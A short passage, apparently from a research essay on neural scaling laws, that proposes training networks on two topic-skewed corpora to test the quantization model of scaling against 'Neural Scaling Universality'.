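Researchers could test the theories against one another by training the same series of networks on two collections drawn from the same documents, with rare topics made much rarer in the second. They would test each series on its own kind of text. If topic frequencies are a fair proxy for the frequencies of quanta, the quantization model predicts that loss falls more steeply with network size on the second collection. *Neural Scaling Universality* predicts the same exponent for both, with different constants. Researchers would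 need a way to sort documents by topic, but they wouldn't need a list of quanta.
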